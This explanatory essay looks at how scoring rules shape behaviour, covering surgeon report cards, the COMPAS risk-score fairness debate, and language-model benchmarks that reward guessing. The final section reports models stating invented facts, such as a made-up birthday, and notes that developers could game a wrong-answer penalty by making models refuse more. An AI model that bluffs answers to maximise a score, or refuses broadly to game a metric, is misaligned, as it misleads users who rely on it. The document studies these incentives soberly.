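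The harm is also puzzlingly large. In the main comparison, every 100 sicker patients had one to two fewer procedures but about two more readmissions for heart failure, so the missing procedures could explain the harm only if each would have prevented more than one readmission. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other unobserved changes in care contributed. The numbers are easier to believe when the comparison is with New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland alone, which gives about three fewer procedures and 1.5 more readmissions per 100 sicker patients.

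Some of the refusals may have helped patients. Bypass patients at non-teaching hospitals were about a sixth less ill than before, as measured by spending, while those at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before. If teaching hospitals are better at difficult cases, a surgeon elsewhere who refers a difficult case to one helps the patient while protecting their own score.

### Why New York's results looked good

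Edward Hannan and colleagues in 1994, and Eric Peterson and colleagues in 1998, found that deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York once reporting began. Peterson's team also found that elderly patients did not lose access to surgery. These findings could both be true even if reporting harmed the sickest patients. In the example above, the death rate after surgery falls from 3.8 to 2.0 per cent when the surgeon refuses the ten, although more of the 100 patients die. Average access can also stay the same if surgeons operate on more healthy people while sick people find it harder to get treatment.

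Dranove and colleagues tested this explanation by applying the earlier method to their own data. When they looked only at patients who had a bypass, reporting appeared to cut deaths within a year by about one percentage point. Peterson's team had found a 0.7-point reduction in deaths within 30 days. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from which patients the researchers counted.

Surgeons in New York may have become better as well as choosier about their patients, so selection may not explain all of the improvement. Dranove and colleagues cite research in which a poorly rated hospital changed how it treated patients, and other research in which highly rated doctors and hospitals gained market share. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from two studies that both improvement and selection occur when report cards are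 public.

Record-keeping can change a score too. If the surgeon in the example recorded more of the ten patients' illnesses, raising the expected deaths from 3.0 to 3.8, the ratio would fall from 1.27 to 1.00 without any change in treatment. This would be gaming if the surgeon exaggerated the illnesses, but it would correct an unfair score if they were real.

Another difficulty is that hospital mortality was also falling in some places without the same reports. The systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* includes a study that found no statistically significant difference between the decline in Cleveland and the decline in the rest of the state. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019) say in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* that reviews mostly find a positive effect on clinical outcomes, possibly including lower mortality, but that the studies differ too much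 for a firm conclusion.

Surgeons have reported becoming more selective. In a 1996 survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, as described by Dranove and colleagues, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass because of the reports. Surgeons who dislike public scoring have a reason to exaggerate its harm, but 59 per cent of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, also said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

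### Angioplasty for patients in shock

Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart is too damaged to pump enough blood, is a difficult case for public reporting because many patients die even with prompt treatment. Doctors often treat it with angioplasty, now usually called percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI). *Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* lists Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington as states with some form of public reporting in cardiovascular care. It cites research in which heart attack patients with shock were less likely to receive PCI in reporting states.

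New York responded by excluding patients with shock from its published PCI results, first as a trial in 2006 and 2007 and then permanently from 2008, according to Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) describes a study that found greater use of PCI for shock and lower in-hospital mortality after the change. The cardiologist Robert Yeh said the result suggested that the new policy had changed doctors' behaviour and "may have improved public health".

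This is better evidence about doctors' motives than a difference between states. If doctors had withheld PCI only because they thought it would not help, excluding patients with shock from the report should not have changed how often they performed it. However, the exclusion also gave doctors a reason to record shock in borderline cases. Adding these milder cases to the group would raise its PCI rate and lower its death rate even if no patient received different care.

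### Three ways to change the report

Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports* describes a later plan to extend the state's exclusions by leaving emergency PCI out of individual doctors' results from the 2018–2021 report onwards. The plan followed concerns that doctors were avoiding high-risk patients and exaggerating their patients' other illnesses. Emergencies would still count in the hospital's results. In the example, excluding the ten patients would give the surgeon a ratio of 1.00 whether or not the surgeon operated on them. This would remove the penalty for operating but also hide how well the surgeon handles such cases.

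Scoring hospitals instead of doctors also reduces the effect of chance, because each score covers more patients. A surgeon who treats 100 patients, with three expected deaths, has about an 8 per cent chance of six or more deaths even if the formula is exactly right. A hospital with ten times as many similar patients would almost never have double its expected deaths by chance.

A better risk model would remove the penalty while still counting the patients. If it gave the ten patients their true risk of 20 per cent, the surgeon's ratio would again be 1.00 with or without them. But doctors are likely to know more about a patient than any database records. Dranove and colleagues point out that two patients can both be recorded as having diabetes even though one has a much more severe or complex case. More detailed records reduce this difference in knowledge but don't eliminate it.

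The states could also report deaths among everyone with an illness, including patients who had no operation. Suppose the report in the example covered all 100 patients and still expected three deaths. Refusing the ten would raise the ratio from 1.27 to 5.3/3.0 = 1.77, so the surgeon would no longer gain by refusing them. California and Wisconsin reported mortality by illness in the 1990s, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign that this changed who had surgery. Heart failure among heart attack patients in those two states fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards.

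Reporting by illness is less informative about any one surgeon, because a patient's survival also depends on the ambulance, the emergency department and the cardiologist. A report on heart attacks would also miss most bypass patients. In 1994, only about a quarter of elderly bypass patients had the operation after a heart attack.

### Public reporting in 2025 and 2026

Pennsylvania's reports now concentrate on hospitals. PHC4's *Cardiac Surgery in Pennsylvania*, with data from 2014 to 2016, reported results for both hospitals and surgeons. In July 2025 PHC4 (2025) announced ratings of hospitals for six heart procedures, covering deaths, readmissions and long stays after the procedure. Readmissions matter because much of the harm that Dranove and colleagues found was heart failure after patients had gone home, which would not appear in a count of deaths in hospital.

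California also rates hospitals on bypass surgery. *Coronary Artery Bypass Graft*, from HCAI, the state's health information department, gives the results for 2024. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons awards stars based on a combination of deaths, complications and other measures. Its latest ratings used data from 941 participants in the United States and Canada, according to Allegheny Health Network (2026), whose flagship hospital received the top rating in five categories.

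Britain still publishes death rates for named surgeons, a practice that followed an inquiry into excess deaths in children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary. Few other countries do this, according to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026). They credit public reporting with modest improvements in some outcomes, but also link it to the avoidance of high-risk cases. They want the figures published with expert interpretation, and more emphasis on improvement than on punishment.

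Patients may struggle to use even a fair measure. Horner (2026) complains in *New York Hospitals Improve in National Quality of Care Ranking* that New York's hospital comparisons are hard to find and run only to 2024. A patient in an emergency has little time to look for them, but a doctor deciding whether to treat that patient may already know how a death would affect the next report.

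## A criminal risk score judged by two definitions of fairness

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called the program "biased against blacks". Northpointe, the company that developed it, analysed the same defendants, scores and arrests and rejected the charge. The two sides defined fairness differently. When one group reoffends more often than another, a score can satisfy both definitions only if it never flags anyone wrongly.

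### Two verdicts on one set of scores

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire about their arrests, friends and family, work, housing, drug use and personality, but not their race. Courts in parts of the United States use the score in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

The method is set out in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth with later arrests. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, because Northpointe's guide says the score is meant to predict a new offence in that period. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.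 ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a flag, since the guide also says that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. For defendants with two years of records, the counts were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |

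The *base rate*, the share of a group who reoffend, was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. The *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags, was 45 per cent for Black defendants (805 out of 1,795) and 23 per cent for white defendants. The *false negative rate* (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag, was 28 per cent for Black defendants and 48 per cent for white defendants. Both kinds of error therefore worked against Black defendants, which was the core of ProPublica's case.

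Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, preferred the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company had a product to defend, but ProPublica's own counts support it on this measure. The PPV was 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

Other critics of ProPublica tested for *calibration*. A score is calibrated between groups if people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, regardless of group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated in the Broward data. The small remaining differences, if anything, favoured Black defendants. Of those not flagged, 35 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 29 per cent of white defendants, so a low score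 slightly understated the risk for Black defendants relative to white ones.

Raising the cut-off doesn't remove the racial gap in false positive rates. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, the rates were 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants. COMPAS has a separate score for violent crime, with false positive rates of 38 and 18 per cent respectively. That score predicts poorly overall, since only about one in five of the people it flagged were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

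ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because the adjustment left out much of the questionnaire, including work and housing, and those answers may explain the remaining gap. Even if they do, people can still dispute whether a court should use them.

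### The arithmetic of the conflict

Chouldechova showed that the four quantities are tied together by an identity. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. In this group *pN* people reoffend, and the score correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. Since a share PPV of all flags are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives:

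FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. Any difference in base rates must then appear in the false positive rates. Suppose a score has a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent in both groups, while the base rate is 50 per cent in Group A and 20 per cent in Group B. For 100 people in each group, the counts are:

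| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Reoffend, not flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Do not reoffend, not flagged | 30 | 72 |
| PPV | 30/50 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |
| FNR | 20/50 = 40% | 8/20 = 40% |
| FPR | 20/50 = 40% | 8/80 = 10% |

The score flags non-reoffenders in Group A at four times the rate in Group B. Equalising the error rates would create a different disparity. If Group B's false positive rate were also 40 per cent, the score would flag 32 of its 80 non-reoffenders. Only 12 of the 44 people flagged in Group B would then reoffend, or 27 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in Group A.

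The same arithmetic accounts for most of the gap in Broward County, where the false positive rate was 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. If white defendants had had the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, their lower base rate alone would have given them a false positive rate of 27 per cent.

The identity applies to a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

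- **Calibration within groups.** Among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30 per cent reoffend.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. There is a short way to see why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. Let *x* be the average score of those who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Then *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to:

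*p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*)

Balance means that *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, so the base rates must be the same too. The exception is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where the fraction is undefined and the prediction is perfect.

When base rates are equal, the simplest way to meet all three conditions is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which is useless for telling who is at higher risk. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so replacing the program with a judge's own estimates of risk would not avoid it.

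### Defendants, judges and the public

A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* points out that a false positive is bad for the offender and a false negative is good. Chouldechova shows that if a flag always adds the same penalty, the average punishment of people who would not reoffend differs between two groups by that penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. If a court in Broward held every flagged defendant for 30 extra days, Black defendants who would not reoffend would be held an average of 13.5 extra days, compared with 7 for white defendants who would not reoffend. The argument reverses if a high score brings a benefit, such as help with finding work.

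A judge cannot use the false positive rate in the same way, because nobody knows at the hearing who will reoffend. The judge sees a score and needs to know how likely a person with that score is to reoffend. If that likelihood depends on race, Kleinberg and colleagues note, the judge has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently. Calibration removes that incentive by making the likelihood at each score the same for every race.

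The public has to pay for both kinds of error, in crimes and in needless detention. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a wrongful flag. If the cost ratio is *c*, flagging a person with risk *r* is worthwhile when *rc* is greater than 1 − *r*, or when *r* is above 1/(1 + *c*). That puts the cut-off at 28 per cent for a ratio of 2.6 and about 6 per cent for a ratio of 15. Even the Broward defendants without a flag reoffended at higher rates than that on average, which is hard to accept as a reason for detention when the new offence may be a misdemeanour. (Makers of language models face a similar choice when they set penalties for wrong answers.)

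Whatever the ratio, using one cut-off for everybody keeps the total harm from errors as low as a given calibrated score allows. Equalising false positive rates usually requires a different cut-off for each group, which means missing more reoffenders in one group or detaining more innocent people in the other. Sharad Goel, in a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, argued that it is often better to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. But he also warned that calibration provides little guarantee of equitable decisions. For example, suppose 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B reoffend. If an analyst gave everyone in Group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in Group B a score of 0.2, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.4 would flag all of Group A and nobody in Group B.

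### Coins, rooms and people

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that unequal error rates do not make a prediction unfair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines people who are each randomly assigned a coin and one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half.

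In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, each room has 10 heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, and the false negative rates are 10 and 40 per cent. The predictor applies the same rule to everyone, regardless of room. It makes more mistakes in room B because coins labelled close to one half are harder to predict. Of the eleven statistical criteria of fairness that Hedden considers, only calibration holds in this example.

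An error rate can change even when nobody is treated differently. Suppose the police bring in another 100 people from Group A over trivial matters, all of whom score low and never reoffend. Group A's false positive rate falls from 40 per cent (20 out of 50) to 13 per cent (20 out of 150), but the 20 people wrongly flagged are no better off.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the label on a coin is a fact about that coin, while a risk score applies other people's records to the defendant. No one can release the same defendant many times to measure how often that person reoffends. They argue that judging people this way conflicts with a right to be treated as an individual, and that fairness may therefore require some protection against the harm of errors, such as equal error rates. Hedden anticipated part of this objection, arguing that his point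 also holds for loans or crime if the predictor is perfectly calibrated and people are assigned to the rooms at random. But race, as he acknowledges, is unlike a randomly assigned room, since it affects both people's lives and the features a score uses.

Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. It leaves open whether they are unfair in Broward, and he accepts that they can be evidence of unfairness. Viganò and colleagues show why the example doesn't settle the Broward case, but they need a further argument to show that a right to individual treatment requires equal error rates, because a person can object to being judged on strangers' records even if the resulting mistakes fall equally on every group.

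Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps. Everyone belongs to many groups, so a score that is calibrated by race need not mean the same thing for any two people who receive it. In the Broward data, ProPublica estimated that among people with scores of 8 to 10, 61 per cent of men reoffended within two years but only 48 per cent of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which the county did not use. An evaluator could check calibration for ever narrower groups, such as Black women under 25, but eventually the groups would contain too few people to check.

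### Arrests as a proxy for crime

Both sides counted arrests, but the court is concerned with crime. Some people commit crimes and are never arrested, and the police arrest some people who have done nothing. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will appear to reoffend more often. In a Canadian study of another risk score, quoted by ProPublica, researchers suggested that bias in the American justice system "may distort the measurement of 'true' recidivism".

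Suppose 50 out of 100 people commit another crime in each of two groups, and the police arrest 80 per cent of the offenders in one group and 40 per cent in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40 and 20 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent in both. A score calibrated to arrests will rate people in the heavily policed group as twice as risky on average, and checking it against more arrest records won't reveal the error. The measured error rates will also be wrong, because a correct flag on any of the 30 offenders who avoid arrest in the lightly policed group counts as a false positive.

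The objection therefore applies to ProPublica's measure as well as Northpointe's. Its importance in Broward depends on how much arrests there differ from crimes committed, which cannot be determined from the arrest records. Better information about offending could narrow or widen the gap between the base rates, but the conflict would remain unless the rates became equal.

### Amsterdam's attempt to choose

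Amsterdam had to choose a definition of fairness for Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers were doing that job at the time. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), officials decided that wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups, which is close to ProPublica's position. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

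Even with them left out, the model was biased. In its first test, in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

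In the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations, the team then gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had contained meaningful errors and more weight to comparable Western applicants. Afterwards, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but this result on past cases did not carry over to new ones. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases, including one against women, remained when the city tried the model on real applicants, and the city scrapped it.

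The reweighting could have made the model more or less accurate, depending on why past investigators had found errors at different rates in different groups. If the groups really differed, the new weights would have made the scores less well calibrated, but if investigators had been harder on migrants, the weights may have corrected a bias in the record. The city's data on past investigations could not fully separate these explanations, just as arrest records cannot show how much crime the police miss.

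The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the whole plan. It wrote in March 2022 that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate. Chouldechova's identity helps explain the concern. At that rate, 30 of every 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. A model that caught 18 of them and wrongly flagged another 18 people would have a false positive rate of 1.9 per cent, yet half of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Dividing the 18 wrongful investigations equally between groups would not answer the council's objection.

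Narayanan (2025) argues more broadly in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. A wrongful flag can mean a phone call about a missing form or weeks without money, and the false positive rate is the same either way. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, published by Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, Hilde Weerts suggests that focusing on preventing fraud might be better.

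### What a better model would change

A more accurate risk formula would have removed the surgeon's reason to refuse frail patients. The dispute over COMPAS is harder to resolve because neither verdict on its fairness depends on a miscalculation or on anyone gaming the score. A better model would help people in both groups, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement over what counts as fair.

Suppose a new model raises the PPV from 60 to 80 per cent in both groups and cuts the FNR from 40 to 20 per cent. The number of people wrongly flagged falls from 20 to 10 in Group A and from 8 to 4 in Group B. The false positive rates are then 20 and 5 per cent, so someone in Group A who does not reoffend is still four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in Group B. With a PPV of 99 per cent and an FNR of 1 per cent, the rates would be 1 and 0.25 per cent. The ratio stays at four because it depends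 only on the base rates, as long as the PPV and FNR are equal across groups. The disparity disappears only when there are no false positives. Even then, a model that missed some reoffenders would not be calibrated, because people with low scores would reoffend at a higher rate in Group A than in Group B.

The court can also change the consequences of a flag without changing any scores. Cutting the extra detention from 30 days to 3 would reduce the difference in average extra detention between innocent Black and white defendants in Broward from 6.4 days to 0.6.

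## Language models scored for right answers or for avoiding wrong ones

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can respond to a question with a guess or with "I don't know". Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An evaluator who subtracts points for wrong answers may rank the same models in the opposite order. As with the court's flags, which ranking to use depends on how much harm a mistake does.

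### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that under the usual scoring a model never does best by declining to answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a very unlikely guess scores better than "I don't know", which always earns 0. OpenAI's companion post, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of guessing a person's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses would average 10 right answers and 3,640 wrong ones, and would rank above a model that declined them all.

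A hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in January, June and July, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai and colleagues also looked at how ten influential benchmarks treat uncertainty. Nine count answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues infer that an honest "I don't know" may score below a partly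 invented answer, though they did not test this.

The survey and the proof show that developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to guess, but not how much hallucination this causes. Some hallucination starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to decline to answer instead. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, in which the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but matched it less closely after further training. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores caused the change.

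### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the other 52 per cent. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent.

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses *k* points, the scores per 100 questions are 22 − 26*k* for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24 − 75*k* for o4-mini. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, scores higher once *k* exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04. It is therefore better for anyone who thinks that 25 wrong answers do more harm than one right answer does good. Because OpenAI rounded the percentages, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06, which is still a very small penalty.

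Out of every 100 questions, the older model attempted 51 more than the newer one and got two more right. If both models knew the same facts, about 4 per cent of its extra guesses were right.

With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. A model that refused every question would score 0, higher than either model. The scores therefore show that gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, is the better of the two, but they don't justify relying on its memory for questions like these.

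OpenAI released the newer model when most leading benchmarks still counted only right answers, so a developer can resist the incentive to reward guessing.

### How sure a model should be

Suppose a model's answer has a probability *c* of being right. Its expected score is *c* − (1 − *c*)*k*, which is better than the 0 for declining when *c* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If *t* is this threshold, then:

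*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure. A threshold of 75 per cent requires a penalty of 3 (Kalai and colleagues print 2, apparently by mistake), and a threshold of 90 per cent requires a penalty of 9. Benchmarks usually have no penalty, so their threshold is zero.

A novelist might ask a language model for historical events that fit her plot. She will check any event she uses, so a wrong suggestion wastes only a moment. If she considers a wrong suggestion a fiftieth as bad as a right one is good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 2 per cent sure. A nurse checking a drug dose might consider a wrong answer 99 times as bad as a right one is good, so the model should answer only when it is more than 99 per cent sure. If a right answer scores 1 point and no answer scores 0, answering when 60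 per cent sure scores an average of 0.59 points for the novelist and −39 for the nurse.

If the SimpleQA percentages held for the novelist's and the nurse's questions, the novelist would prefer o4-mini, which would score 22.5 points to gpt-5-thinking-mini's 21.5. The nurse would find gpt-5-thinking-mini less harmful but should look up the dose elsewhere.

Kalai and colleagues accept that no benchmark can match its penalty to every user. They propose that the instructions for each question state the threshold and the penalty, as some exams do, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. To see why this matters, suppose a model is 95 per cent sure of 40 answers, 60 per cent sure of 30 and 10 per cent sure of another 30, and that its confidence is accurate. Its expected score depends on which questions it answers:

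| Questions answered | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 59 | 18 | −310 |
| The 70 it is at least 60% sure of | 56 | 42 | −70 |
| The 40 it is 95% sure of | 38 | 36 | 20 |

Each policy scores best at only one of the three penalties. If the instructions state the penalty, the model can use the best policy each time. Kalai and colleagues therefore think one model could be best at every threshold if the instructions state the threshold, but that generally no model will be best at all of them if the instructions leave it out.

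Stating the penalty could also help explain a bad score. If o4-mini's errors fell sharply when its instructions said that each wrong answer would lose three points, it had probably been guessing because wrong answers carried no penalty. If the errors stayed near 75 per cent, the model would seem unable to identify which of its answers are likely to be right, or to follow the instruction.

### How a penalty reorders the best models

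Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a penalty of 1 in its benchmark AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't state the penalty. Models have to answer from memory, without searching the web.

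When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate models, with 39 per cent right. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on 36 per cent but came first on the main score, with 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The reversal was larger between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much cheaper model that was right only 16 per cent of the time but had a higher main score than GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues also report each model's *hallucination rate*, the share of the questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly. This was 26 per cent for Haiku and 81 per cent for GPT-5. Haiku was therefore wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49 per cent, which gives them main scores of about −6 and −10.

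Different models still led on different measures in 2026. In Artificial Analysis's April results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 per cent, while a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 per cent. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent, but came third on the main score, with 46. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first on the main score, with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, with 48. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent.

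These figures imply that Fable was wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions. Carbon, which had a hallucination rate of 11 per cent, must have been right on about 59 per cent and wrong on about 5 per cent. From this it is possible to estimate how the two would score with other penalties:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
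| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

The order flips at a penalty of about 0.5, which corresponds to a threshold of about one third. At that point, the two models' scores are too close to separate because of rounding. These estimates assume that the models would answer the same questions whatever the penalty, but either might become more cautious if its instructions stated a higher penalty.

Argon was not in the top three on the main score, so it answered at most about 48 per cent of questions correctly. It can overtake Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer is roughly four points or more. Of the nurse and the novelist, only the nurse has a reason to consider it.

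A model's rank can also depend on the subject. In the original test, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. The nurse would learn more from the health results than from the overall score, though a model that does well in health overall may still be weak on drug doses.

### Refusals that annoy users

One objection to penalising wrong answers is that users may prefer a doubtful answer to no answer. If a wrong answer loses *k* points and a refusal loses *r*, the model should answer when its probability of being right, *c*, is greater than (*k* − *r*)/(1 + *k*). When *k* is 1, raising *r* from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 50 to 25 per cent. The threshold reaches zero when a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, as it does on most benchmarks.

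That position is hard to defend for factual questions. With the same two penalties, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −30 on SimpleQA and o4-mini −51.5. A user would have to dislike refusals almost as much as wrong answers to prefer o4-mini, the older model. Asking users which reply they prefer would not settle this, since someone who doesn't notice that an answer is wrong may well approve of it.

A model can also give some information without claiming to be sure. Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions include a question about who proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply is that the model doesn't know, but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The answer is Ginet, but the reply counts as not attempted and earns 0. Many users would find two names, one of them right, more useful than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem and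 call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy".

### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

The threshold rule works only if a model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model gives 90 per cent confidence to each answer in a set, but only 60 per cent of them are right. With a penalty of 3, that confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points per answer, but the model actually loses 0.6. Kalai and colleagues report that on Humanity's Last Exam most models had a calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, above 70 per cent.

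Overconfidence is a reason to distrust a model that says it is 99 per cent sure of a drug dose. It is a weaker objection to scoring with penalties, because an overconfident model loses points for its mistakes whatever confidence it states. Accurate confidence estimates also don't guarantee useful answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always says it is 0 per cent confident has no calibration error. They suggest telling models to answer only when their confidence is above a given threshold, and checking how their accuracy and error rates change as the threshold rises.

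### Gaming the penalty

Developers can optimise for a published penalty just as they can for accuracy, most easily by making a model refuse more. A model that declined every question on AA-Omniscience would have had a hallucination rate of 0 per cent and, in November 2025, a main score good enough for fourth place. In practice, every model attempted at least 42 per cent of the questions. By October 2026, refusing everything would no longer have put a model near the top, because the best models scored far above zero. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, so that a model answering everything with 50 per cent accuracy would score 25 instead of 0.

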